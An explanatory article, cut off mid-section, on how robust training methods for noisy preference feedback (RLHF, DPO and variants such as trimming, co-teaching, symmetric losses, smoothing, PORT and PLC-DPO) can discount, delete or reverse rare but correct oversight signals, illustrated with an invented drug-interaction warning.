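# How robust training on noisy feedback can discard rare but important signals

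## Which feedback is noisy, and which rare signals could be lost in cleaning it?

Companies first train a language model to predict the text in a very large collection, then use feedback in later stages of training. People, and increasingly other AI systems, compare answers, score them, flag dangerous ones or write corrections, and training moves the model towards the answers that the feedback favours. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An oversight signal is any label, preference, correction or warning that people or their tools give to steer or check an AI system.

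Some of these signals are wrong because annotators get tired, misread the task or lack the knowledge to judge it. A few annotators may also try to sabotage it. Researchers call wrong labels "label noise", whatever their cause, and have developed many methods of robust training to limit the damage. These methods give suspicious examples less weight, delete them or reverse their labels. Most treat an example as suspicious when the model gave its label a low probability. But a correct warning about a rare danger can get the same low probability as an accidental click. Such a warning is a "rare correction", meaning a correct oversight signal about a kind of case that seldom appears in the data.

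### From a judgement to a training example

The most common record of feedback is the preference pair, which holds a prompt and two answers, with the one somebody judged better labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Datasets can also hold rankings, scores and written critiques, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A written correction can be stored as a preference pair too, with the corrected answer as chosen and the original as rejected.

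*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a label that is plainly the wrong way round, taken from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. A user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. One answer suggests a large dog bed, a pillow or some toys. The annotator chose the other answer, which suggests talking with the dog and letting it explain what it needs.

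A reward model learns from such pairs to give every answer a score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability that the chosen answer is the better one:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of chosen − score of rejected))

The loss is −log P, which is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. Suppose a sensible reward model scores the dog bed two points above the talk with the dog. The recorded choice then has a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13. If the annotator had chosen the dog bed, the probability would have been 0.88 and the loss 0.13.

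In RLHF, the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but scores an answer by how much more likely the language model is to write it than a frozen earlier copy is. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that each pair's pull on the model in DPO is proportional to 1 − P. The mistaken dog label pulls with a strength of 0.88, while the correct one would pull with 0.12. This is why a few errors can do outsized harm, and why a few rare corrections can teach a model something if they stay in the data.

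### How much preference data is wrong?

There is no answer key for "the better answer", so every estimate of noise compares the recorded judgement with some other judgement.

Several teams use models to look for noisy preference labels. Yeh and colleagues ran eight highly ranked reward models over HH-RLHF and counted how many agreed with each human choice. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared one reward model's preferences with the labels in five open datasets. The model disagreed with the labels at similar rates in four of them, and less often in the fifth, which contains only coding tasks. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

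Other estimates of noise come from comparing human judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their choices three days later without seeing their first ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) searched two datasets for near-identical items scored by the same person and counted score gaps of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports how often experts agreed, with three judging each of 5,651 pairs. Only *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) had something like an answer key, the programmed reward for its robot-hand tasks.

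| Second judgement | Data | Share in conflict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight reward models, at most three of which agree with the label | HH-RLHF | 25.8% | Yeh and colleagues |
| One reward model | TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer | 20–30% | Djuhera and colleagues |
| Cleanlab | PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.4% | Pan and colleagues |
| Cleanlab | HelpSteer | 3.6% | Pan and colleagues |
| Cleanlab | UltraFeedback | 6.1% | Pan and colleagues |
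| Cleanlab | HH-RLHF | 39.0% | Pan and colleagues |
| Cleanlab | SHP | 47.8% | Pan and colleagues |
| Same person, three days later | 75 repeated choices | 32.0% | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* |
| Same person, near-identical item | PRISM | 19.9% | Ghafouri and colleagues |
| Same person, near-identical item | PluriHarms | 35.7% | Ghafouri and colleagues |
| Another expert | Research reports | 28.6% | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* |
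| Programmed reward | Robot-hand tasks | 55–60% | *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* |

HelpSteer appears twice, at 3.6% and at 20–30%, but the two figures measure different things. Pan and colleagues worked with scores for single answers, while Djuhera and colleagues asked which of two answers was better. The same difference probably inflates the Cleanlab figure for HH-RLHF. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples there, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that they labelled each answer separately as good or bad. This is harder than comparing two answers, since a rejected answer may still be decent. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), a classifier was 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate on single answers than on pairs.

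AI models used to check feedback also make mistakes. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, flagged suspicious ratings in HelpSteer2 and had an AI arbitrator examine 70 of the resulting pairs. It confirmed 18 as real contradictions, compared with 4 of 70 in a random comparison set. By its judgment, about three out of four flags were still false alarms. Using several strong models doesn't remove the uncertainty. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), three leading models gave the same verdict on 81.5% of 454 grading criteria, and the paper warns that even their majority vote is not ground truth.

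It is also unclear what counts as an error. When people in the three-day test had only slightly preferred one answer, they picked the same side again 58.6% of the time, not much better than chance, so it would be odd to call either choice a mistake. For the robot hand, human choices contradicted the programmed reward more than half the time. That is worse than chance, so the annotators were probably judging something other than what the reward measured.

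Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, separate two kinds of noise that these percentages combine. In the first, every label has the same chance of being flipped, as with careless clicking. In the second, the chance grows as the two answers get closer in quality. The table suggests that a second opinion would reverse about a quarter of the choices in a dataset such as HH-RLHF, and that clear mistakes are much rarer. All eight reward models disagreed with the human label in only 7.1% of HH-RLHF pairs.

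### What wrong labels do to a model

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, give a simple pair: one answer names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other names Sydney. If somebody flips the label, training rewards the Sydney answer. One such pair among thousands of correct ones may change little. But a large network can also memorize individual examples, errors included, and ordinary training pushes it to do so. *CleanRM* (2026) and Pan and colleagues both show this with a short piece of algebra. If the label on an example is wrong with probability ρ, then

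expected loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on the true label + ρ × loss on the wrong label

Lowering the total means lowering both parts, and where ρ is high the wrong label dominates.

This damage also affects the language model trained against the reward model. Pan and colleagues deliberately flipped 20% of the training labels. Their robust method cut the reward model's squared error on HelpSteer from 0.083 to 0.063. When they used reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model, the share of safe replies to one set of toxic requests rose from 21.7% with ordinary training to 26.8% with the robust method. On HarmBench, a broader test of harmful requests, the share rose less, from 72.7% to 74.5%. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can lower a model's win rate by 30%.

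Noise is sometimes less harmful than this. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that the later stages of training withstand erroneous rewards. Im and Li prove that, under their assumptions, error stays near zero as more labels are randomly flipped, provided that good and bad answers are easy to tell apart and there are plenty of examples. Their bound on tolerable noise becomes stricter as the number of examples falls. The theorem covers a dataset as a whole, but it suggests that rare kinds of case may need more protection from noise than common ones, because a few flipped labels can outweigh the correct ones when there are only a handful of examples.

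There is therefore a good case for cleaning, and it can remove a lot of data. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods that delete or reverse suspicious preference pairs. For the two methods where they varied the amount removed, they judged that removing 20–30% of the data worked best. They also found correct labels among the pairs that one method had flagged. They could not measure how many correct labels each method discarded, because they had no known correct labels to check against.

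### Four reasons for a high loss

An example can have a high loss because its label is wrong. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a prompt whose answer had to be only a single number between 1 and 14. The chosen answer gave the right number, 13, but followed it with a long series of further problems and solutions, many of them incorrect. The robust method estimated a 3.7% chance that this label was right, and few people would object to discarding it.

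The case may instead be rare. In an invented example, a patient who takes methotrexate for arthritis asks an assistant about a urinary infection. One answer recommends trimethoprim, a common antibiotic, without hesitation. The other tells the patient to call a pharmacist first, because the two drugs together can damage the bone marrow. Most annotators have never heard of the interaction and prefer the confident answer. One annotator knows about it and chooses the warning. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists knowledge gaps of this kind among the causes of unreliable feedback. If the rest of the dataset holds thousands of pairs in which a direct answer beat one that sent the user elsewhere, a model trained on them might well give the warning a probability of 0.12. The loss would then be 2.13, the same as for the dog's Christmas present.

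Members of a minority group may judge content differently from the majority. For example, one of the few annotators from a small religious community might mark a joke about its funeral rites as demeaning, while all the other annotators see harmless humour. The label accurately records what that person thinks, but a model that has learned the majority's view will give it a low probability.

The task may also be too hard for the model. Suppose a software reviewer compares two fixes to a program and prefers the one that avoids a bug that appears only when two users save at the same time. Other skilled reviewers would agree, and the dataset may contain many such bugs. A small reward model that cannot follow the timing will give each fix a 50% chance of being preferred, for a loss of 0.69. If it has learned to favour tidy comments, and the faulty fix has tidier ones, the loss will be higher.

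Real datasets contain such mixtures. Yeh and colleagues had three annotators re-examine a sample of HH-RLHF pairs, then looked for the causes of disagreement in pairs where all eight reward models and most of the annotators opposed the original label. Even there, mislabelling explained only 64% of cases. Another 18% came from differences in taste or in standards for a good answer. In the remaining 18%, both answers were harmful, irrelevant or false.

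### Rare cases and rare people

The drug warning is rare because few prompts concern that combination of drugs, and any competent pharmacist would confirm it. The objection to the joke is rare because few annotators come from that community, though jokes about religion may be common in the data. Machine-learning papers often use "minority group" for both, meaning any part of the data with far fewer examples than the others, but the two need different remedies. To keep correct labels on rare topics, a team needs to know what each prompt is about and find somebody qualified to check the label. When the label reflects the views of annotators from a small group, the team needs to know who gave it and then decide whose judgement the model should follow, since subject expertise can't settle that choice.

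Dissent also differs from inconsistency. One annotator studied by Ghafouri and colleagues rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is clearly noise. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive", when most people read it as "informative", will repeatedly disagree with the majority while being consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that annotators' demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency, so inconsistent labels are a poor way to identify members of a minority.

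A rare or dissenting label can still be wrong. Another annotator in the same study gave instructions for disabling a reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The 0 may well be a lone dissent, but there is no reason to protect it. Erratic annotators in that dataset also tended to be more lenient about harm, and filtering them out changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so keeping every odd label would also reduce safety. An annotator who wrongly believed that paracetamol and vitamin C are a deadly mixture would show the same single surprising preference for the cautious answer as the one who knew about methotrexate, and someone would need to check a pharmacology reference to tell them apart.

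## How do robust methods decide how much an example counts?

Looking up every surprising label in a reference book would take too long, so robust methods rely on numbers that training already produces, mainly the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. They use these numbers in different ways, and some methods called "robust" do not reduce the effect of surprising examples at all.

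### The pull of one pair

The Bradley–Terry model calculates p, the probability of the recorded choice, from the margin m, which is the chosen answer's score minus the other answer's. The slope of the loss determines how far and in which direction each training step moves m. A pair's "pull" is the negative of that slope. A positive pull moves the model towards the recorded choice, and a negative one moves it towards the other answer.

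When m grows, p grows at the rate p(1 − p). The ordinary loss, −log p, changes with p at the rate −1/p. Multiplying the two and reversing the sign gives the strength already quoted for DPO:

pull in ordinary training = 1 − p

For example, the model might give a probability of only 0.05 to a pair that is a more extreme version of the methotrexate warning, and 0.6 to an ordinary pair. Their pulls are then 0.95 and 0.40, so the surprising pair counts as much as about 2.4 ordinary ones. This ratio matters more than the size of either pull, because multiplying every pull by the same amount has much the same effect as changing the size of the training steps.

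At the start of DPO, no pair is surprising. The model and its frozen copy are identical, so every margin is zero and every p is 0.5. The drug warning becomes surprising only as thousands of other pairs teach the model to prefer direct answers and this preference extends to the question about trimethoprim. A method that discounts surprising pairs therefore compares each pair with what the model has learned from the rest of the data.

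### Trimming

The crudest rule removes the examples that the model fits worst. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) starts from the observation that image models, early in training, are more often right about correctly labelled examples than about corrupted ones. This held when 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, were random errors, and also when the errors were systematic. Systematically mislabelling 30% of the cars as aeroplanes, and treating the other classes the same way, cut one network's accuracy from over 90% to about 70%.

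Their method works in rounds:

1. Train a model on all the examples.
2. Compute the loss of every example under the current model.
3. Keep a fixed share of the examples, say 85%, with the lowest losses.
4. Train on those examples alone, then return to step 2.

An example outside the kept share has no influence on training in that round. The share is fixed, so a method set to keep 85% of the data removes the other 15% even if every label is correct.

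For linear models, Shen and Sanghavi prove that each round at least halves the model's error, down to a floor that depends on the ordinary noise in the data. The proof requires that a large enough share of the examples be clean and that the method keep a smaller share than that, so the guarantee holds only if the method throws away some correct examples. If 10% of the labels are wrong and the method keeps 85% of the examples, at least a third of what it removes is correct.

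That does little harm if the lost examples resemble the ones that remain. Another of their theorems covers data in which they differ, because the examples come from several groups that each follow their own linear rule. If one group's share of the data is larger than the kept share, and the model starts close enough to that group's rule, each round brings it closer. The analysis treats all the other examples as bad samples, although every one of them is correct by its own group's rule. With a kept share of 85%, only a group that makes up more than 85% of the data meets the size condition. Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, warn of a similar effect in real data, where trimming can remove a disproportionate share of the smallest group because that group has the highest loss.

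### Two networks that choose for each other

A network that picks its own training examples can reinforce its mistakes. If it keeps a mislabelled picture, training on that picture lowers its loss, so the network is likely to keep it again. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) uses two networks to try to break this loop. They have the same design but start from different random settings. Both receive the same small batch and rank its examples by loss, and each then trains on the low-loss examples that the other picked. Since the two networks make somewhat different mistakes, each may filter out mislabelled examples that the other would have kept.

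The share of each batch that the networks keep starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first ten passes through the data, until it equals one minus the noise rate, which Han and colleagues supplied to the method. With 45% wrong labels, the networks keep 78% of each batch after five passes and 55% from the tenth onwards, or about 70 examples out of 128. This gradual decline relies on large networks learning clean and easy patterns in the first few passes and memorizing wrong labels later. By the time the networks could memorize the errors, the method has stopped training on them.

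Co-teaching works well on handwritten digits. When Han and colleagues changed 45% of the labels for each digit to one particular wrong digit, ordinary training reached 56.5% accuracy, a single network that selected its own training examples reached 80.9%, and co-teaching reached 87.6%. With 20% random label errors, the accuracies were 94.1%, 96.7% and 97.3%, respectively.

However, each digit makes up about a tenth of that collection, so the experiment has no rare kind of example. Correctly labeled examples there are also easy to learn, which may not be true elsewhere. A network may need many passes to learn an uncommon case, even when its label is correct. A second network is unlikely to help much, because both have trained on the same data, in which direct answers nearly always win. Both would probably give the drug warning a high loss, so neither would select it for training the other.

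### Losses that fade out surprising examples

Trimming needs a cut-off, but a different loss function can reduce the effect of surprising examples gradually. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed one for image classifiers in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018). Applied to a preference pair, it is

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula turns into the ordinary loss. At q = 1 it becomes 1 − p, a form of the mean absolute error, which earlier researchers had proved robust to wrong labels. The slope with respect to p is −p^(q−1), and multiplying by p(1 − p) as before gives

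pull = p^q (1 − p)

The extra factor p^q is close to 1 for pairs whose labels the model already gives a high probability and close to 0 for surprising pairs, whose labels it gives a low probability. With q = 0.7, the surprising pair's pull falls from 0.95 to 0.117, while the ordinary pair's falls only from 0.40 to 0.280. The surprising pair counts about 2.4 times as much as the ordinary pair in standard training, but only about 0.42 times as much with the extra factor.

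The pull is strongest at p = q / (1 + q), or 0.41 in this example, and weakens on both sides. A rare correction can therefore regain influence if similar pairs raise its probability. If a few such pairs raise it from 0.05 to 0.2, the correction's pull more than doubles, to 0.26, and the pairs can keep raising one another's probabilities. A lone correction with a probability of 0.01 has a pull of 0.04, and the model may never learn it.

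Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, apply a related idea to language models. A loss is symmetric if its value for the recorded label and its value for the reversed label always add up to the same constant K. If every label has the same chance e of being wrong, the expected loss is

(1 − e) × loss + e × (K − loss) = (1 − 2e) × loss + eK

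As long as e is below one half, the noise only scales the loss down and adds a constant. Neither change affects which model has the lowest loss, so with unlimited data the noisy labels lead to the same model as clean ones.

The loss 1 − p is symmetric because 1 − p and p add to 1. Nishimori and colleagues call it the sigmoid loss, and its pull is p(1 − p), or 0.048 for the surprising pair. Another symmetric loss, the ramp loss, has a pull of one half while the margin lies between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, so it excludes any pair with p below 0.27, much as trimming would. But the "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, is also symmetric, and its pull is 1 for every pair. The theorem on protection against random errors therefore doesn't require a method to discount surprising examples.

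Discounting seems to help in practice. Nishimori and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of digit images, where the larger digit usually won, and flipped 40% of the labels. Accuracy was 58.3% with the ordinary loss, 61.6% with the unhinged loss, 68.8% with the sigmoid loss and 70.8% with the ramp loss. On clean labels, the unhinged loss reached 77.7%, while the others reached about 90%. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, again with 40% of the labels flipped. An AI judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers 55.5% of the time with DPO and 60.7% of the time with the sigmoid loss.

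The guarantee has two gaps that matter for rare corrections. First, it assumes that errors are equally likely whatever the content, but Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real errors often depend on the content. Second, a symmetric loss recovers which answer is better but not by how much. A reward model could score the advice to call a pharmacist above the unqualified prescription, but by no more than it scores a slightly neater paragraph above a messier one.

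### Smoothing and loss correction

Two well-known variants of DPO handle noise by assuming a flip rate e, the share of preference labels that are reversed, and treating every pair as equally likely to be mislabeled.

Conservative DPO, which Zhu and colleagues trace to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, uses label smoothing. It trains on a mixture of the recorded label and its opposite:

loss = −(1 − e) log p − e log(1 − p)

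The recorded label pulls one way with a strength of (1 − e)(1 − p), and the opposite label pulls back with a strength of ep. The difference simplifies to

pull = 1 − e − p

Smoothing subtracts e from every pull. With e = 0.1, the surprising pair's pull falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and the ordinary pair's from 0.40 to 0.30. Zhu and colleagues describe this as uniform shrinkage, which is fair for the words within one answer but not across pairs. The surprising pair loses 11% of its pull and the ordinary pair loses 25%, so the surprising pair now counts for more relative to the others. Smoothing mainly affects pairs that are easy for the model. Above p = 0.9 the pull turns negative, which stops the model from becoming too sure of any label.

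Loss correction comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. Instead of adding some of the opposite label's loss, it subtracts some:

loss = [−(1 − e) log p + e log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2e)

pull = [(1 − e)(1 − p) + ep] / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.1, the pulls are 1.075 for the surprising pair and 0.525 for the ordinary one. The formula simplifies to 1 − p + e / (1 − 2e), so the correction raises every pull by the same amount, here 0.125, compared with ordinary training.

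Pulling harder on every label, errors included, corrects for noise because the extra pull from the correct labels cancels the errors on average. This works without identifying which labels are wrong. Suppose ten annotators judge the same pair, one of them gets it wrong, and the model gives the truly better answer a probability of 0.6. The nine correct labels each pull towards that answer with a strength of 0.525. The wrong label favours the answer with a probability of 0.4, so it pulls the other way with a strength of 0.725. The average pull is (9 × 0.525 − 0.725) / 10 = 0.40, which is exactly what a clean label would give without the correction.

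| Method | Pull | Surprising pair, p = 0.05 | Ordinary pair, p = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 − p | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| Trimming | 1 − p if kept, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Ramp loss | 0.5 if m is between −1 and 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Sigmoid loss | p(1 − p) | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.2 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | p^q (1 − p) | 0.117 | 0.280 | 0.4 |
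| Unhinged loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss correction, e = 0.1 | [(1 − e)(1 − p) + ep] / (1 − 2e) | 1.075 | 0.525 | 2.0 |
| Smoothing, e = 0.1 | 1 − e − p | 0.85 | 0.30 | 2.8 |

Trimming, the ramp and sigmoid losses, and generalized cross-entropy discount surprising examples, but not all robust methods do. Under smoothing and loss correction, a rare correction still counts at least twice as much as an ordinary pair. Two other variants of DPO, Dr. DPO and DPO-PRO, also let surprising pairs influence training. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proves that under Dr. DPO, which gives each pair a single weight, the influence of a flipped pair does not vanish however implausible the pair becomes. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) presents DPO-PRO, which is based on distributionally robust optimization.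 DPO-PRO is identical to ordinary DPO on yes-or-no labels and, on graded labels, shifts weight towards the answer that the model disfavours.

Loss correction gives weaker guarantees as the labels get noisier, though. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the trained model's shortfall that grows with 1 / (1 − 2e), where e is the flip rate. This factor is 1.25 at a flip rate of 10% and 5 at 40%. Since the bound also shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, a dataset with 40% flips would need 25 times as many pairs as a clean one for the same guarantee. The method also depends on a good estimate of the noise. Han and colleagues tested an image-classification version that uses an ordinary network to estimate which digits annotators confuse. With 20% random errors, it was the most accurate of the seven methods they compared, at 98.8%. With 45% of each digit's labels moved to one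 other digit, its accuracy fell to 0.24%. Guessing would have given 10%, so the method had presumably learned the confusion in reverse.

Using a single flip rate for the whole dataset can also cause errors on rare topics. If annotators get 10% of all pairs wrong but 60% of those about drug interactions, a correction that assumes 10% still trains the model towards the wrong answer on that topic. When several people voted on the same pair, the correction also exaggerates the majority's lead.

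The gains from these two variants differ between experiments. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Nishimori and colleagues measured a win rate of 55.5% for DPO, 54.4% for smoothing and 55.2% for loss correction, even though they gave the correction the true flip rate. Zhu and colleagues found clear benefits on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With 30% of the labels flipped, DPO scored 56.8%, smoothing 60.5% and correction 62.1%. The two experiments used different models, data and judges. In both, the best methods treated some pairs or words as more suspect than others.

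### Weighting single words

All the methods so far give one weight to a whole pair. PORT, by Zhu and colleagues, gives a separate weight to each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model handles as a unit. They argue that one weight per pair is too coarse because a rejected answer may contain several sound steps and a chosen one may contain a mistake.

The method takes a batch of pairs, collects the probability that the model gives to each token in every answer, and ranks all the tokens from least to most likely. It then goes through each pair position by position, comparing the rank of the chosen answer's token with that of the rejected answer's token. Ranks run from 0 to 1, and the weight is

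weight = γ × e^(−ρ × (rank of rejected token − rank of chosen token))

If somebody has flipped the label on the Canberra pair, the "rejected" answer contains "Canberra" where the "chosen" one contains "Sydney". The model probably assigns "Canberra" a higher probability, so the gap is positive and the weight falls. Both answers begin with "The capital of Australia is", so the gap at those positions is zero and their weight stays moderate. The comparison is cruder later in the answers, because the fifteenth word of one may be unrelated to the fifteenth word of the other.

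PORT reduces the weight of suspicious tokens less than its description suggests. Zhu and colleagues set ρ to 0.3 and γ to 1.5. The rank gap lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02, and the most suspicious token keeps 55% of the weight of the least suspicious one. The weights apply inside the margin, so the pair as a whole still has the usual pull of 1 − p, with p now computed from the weighted tokens. A surprising pair therefore still has a strong influence, but less of that influence goes to the words the model finds unlikely. In the drug warning, those might be the words that tell the patient to stop and call somebody.

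In the theory behind PORT, Zhu and colleagues show that a token's weight should ideally fall as the chance of a label flip rises and as the token's effect on the model grows. Both quantities are hard to obtain during training, so PORT uses the rank gap instead. Across 8,752 tokens, the rank gap had a correlation of 0.45 with an estimate of the two combined, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Zhu and colleagues also show that, if labels flip at random, reducing weights does not help near the start of training, because it removes more correct signal than noise. It starts to help once the model separates most clean pairs by a comfortable margin. A model may reach that point early for common requests and much later, or never, for a kind of case that it has seen only five times. For those rare cases, the same weights could still be doing harm at the end of training.

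Zhu and colleagues showed the effect of the weights on 128 pairs from HH-RLHF. In half of the pairs, the untrained model already ranked the chosen answer well above the other, and in the second half it hardly distinguished the two answers. Ordinary DPO lowered the loss on both halves at nearly the same speed, while PORT lowered it much more slowly on the second half. Those pairs are more likely to be mislabeled, but an independent reward model agreed with 59.4% of their labels, so PORT also slowed learning from many labels that were probably right.

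PORT performs well on average. On AlpacaFarm with 30% of labels flipped, its win rate was 67.6%, compared with 56.8% for DPO. After training on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF with the same noise, the share of safe replies rose from 42% to 55%. However, that test used only 100 prompts, and a reply could count as safe without addressing the danger. When one prompt asked how to take a sister for a walk by the river and push her in, the PORT model rambled about a family's Mother's Day, and the classifier counted the reply as harmless. A test like this can detect a general decline in dangerous replies, but it can't show whether a model has kept a specific warning.

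### Reversing the label

Removing a reversed label wastes information, since the opposite label would be correct. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) try to recover that information during training by treating every pair as a blend of three possibilities: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the two answers are too close to call.

For each pair, the method measures how far the margin lies above or below the recent average, in standard deviations. A margin well above average gives most of the weight to "right", one well below gives most to "reversed", and one near the average raises the weight of "too close". In the weighted loss, "right" contributes the ordinary loss, "reversed" contributes the loss with the two answers swapped, and "too close" contributes a term that pushes the margin towards zero. For the first 7% of training, the method uses only ordinary DPO because the margins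 aren't yet very informative. It then mixes in the correction, more strongly where one of the three possibilities stands out.

For a pair with p below 0.5, the formulas work out to

pull = 1 − p − (correction strength × weight on "reversed")

The correction strength reaches at most 0.85 in their main settings. Suppose a pair lies two standard deviations below average and the three possibilities start out equal. The weight on "reversed" is then 0.99, and multiplying it by the maximum correction strength gives 0.84. A pair with p = 0.05 would have a pull of 0.11, almost the same as under generalized cross-entropy. A pair with p = 0.4 would have a pull of −0.24, so the model would learn the opposite of what the annotator recorded. Because "surprising" here means surprising compared with other recent pairs, this can happen to a pair that the model finds only slightly unlikely. That is probably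 the usual case, since Cho and colleagues scale the scores in a way that tends to keep p near 0.5.

Reversal substantially improves average quality. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method beat ordinary DPO in 59.0% of comparisons, compared with 51.6% without the "reversed" option and 53.4% for a version that only gave uncertain pairs less weight. Without the warm-up and the confidence rule, the method won only 48.9%, worse than ordinary DPO, so early reversals are risky. The gains nearly disappeared on two datasets that were fairly clean to begin with, where the full method won 50.6% and 50.2% of comparisons.

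The method picks out flipped labels much less precisely than these averages suggest. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, the average weight on "reversed" was 0.473 for the flipped pairs and 0.197 for the rest. Since the untouched pairs were four times as numerous, they received about 62% of all the reversing weight. In a harder test, the team flipped labels on difficult pairs. With 5% flipped, the average "reversed" weight was higher for the untouched pairs (0.275) than for the flipped ones (0.074), and "reversed" was the leading option for 26% of all pairs. The flipped pairs got the higher weight only when 30% of the labels were flipped, at 0.554 against 0.434.

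Some of those untouched labels were surely wrong already. A separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in clean UltraFeedback data, and the "reversed" weight predicted these disagreements fairly well. But agreement between two models doesn't establish that a label is wrong in a rare case, because both models may lack the same information. Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as an audit of the data, and note that the margin can mislead when the model and its frozen copy share systematic errors. A shared preference for confident medical answers would be one such error.

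### What happens to a correct but surprising label

Discounting a rare correction does less harm than removing it or reversing its label. The discounted label still moves the model in the right direction, and its influence can recover as the model learns from similar examples. Adding more such examples, or giving them extra weight, can make up for the discount.

When a method removes an example, the label no longer affects training, so the model has to learn the point from something else. The harm depends on whether the example can return. Iterative trimming recomputes every loss in each round, and co-teaching does so for every batch, so an example comes back if its loss falls far enough. If a team deletes pairs before training begins, as Selective DPO does with pairs that are too difficult for the model, those pairs cannot return.

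Reversing a label is worse than removing it, because the correct label becomes evidence for the wrong answer. A full reversal changes the pull from 1 − p to −p, a difference of 1 for any p. At p = 0.05 the reversed pull is only −0.05, since the model already gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.95. The pull toward the wrong answer is strongest when the model gives both answers similar probabilities. At p = 0.45, reversal changes the pull from 0.55 to −0.45. If five annotators have each recorded the methotrexate warning correctly, removing two of their labels leaves three for the warning and none against. Reversing two leaves three for and two against, and reversing three makes the warning the minority view.

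When a label really is wrong, reversing it does the most good, removing it does less, and keeping it does harm. Suppose a method flags 100 labels and 60 of them are mistakes. Keeping them all leaves 40 right and 60 wrong, removing them leaves none, and reversing them leaves 60 right and 40 wrong. On average, reversal gives the best result. But if the 60 mistakes concern everyday questions, thousands of other pairs already favour the right answers, so fixing these labels changes little. And if the 40 correct labels include the dataset's only five about methotrexate, reversal makes all five favour the dangerous prescription.

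## Can a model's loss tell a mistake from a rare truth?

Trimming, co-teaching and losses that give less weight to surprising examples all depend on correct labels usually having a lower loss than wrong ones. This is often true because neural networks tend to fit wrong labels late in training. But they also learn rare cases late, so a correct label on a rare case can have a high loss too.

### Common patterns come first

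Co-teaching relies on networks learning shared patterns before they memorize individual examples. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found this order by comparing training on real data with training on noise. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 photographs of cats, and careless annotators have labelled 100 of them as one of nine other animals. The 900 correct labels all train the model to connect whiskers and pointed ears with "cat", while each wrong animal appears as the label on only about 11 photographs. Early in training, the model will therefore predict "cat" for nearly all 1,000 photographs, and the 100 wrong labels will have a high loss until the model fits them one by one later in training.

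A correct label on an unusual case keeps a high loss for a similar reason, because few other examples pull in its direction.

The gap between right and wrong labels also depends on the kind of mistake. For *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019), Jiang, Huang and colleagues collected 212,588 images, mostly by searching Google for class names, and had three to five people check each label. They then replaced up to 80% of the images in two collections with wrongly labelled web images, and compared the effect with that of random label changes. With random errors, accuracy on clean test images peaked early and then dropped as the networks memorized the errors. With web errors, the drop was much smaller, and close to zero for photographs of car models, which suggests that the networks weren't learning the correct pattern first. MentorNet, a method that favours low-loss examples, raised average peak accuracy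 on the more general collection from 58.3% to 61.8% with random errors, but only from 64.9% to 65.1% with web errors.

Web errors did less damage overall, but they were harder to filter out because the wrong images resembled the right ones. Mistakes in human feedback are probably more like web errors. An annotator who prefers the confident prescription to the methotrexate warning has made a plausible mistake, and other annotators are likely to make it too.

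### When correct labels must have the lower loss

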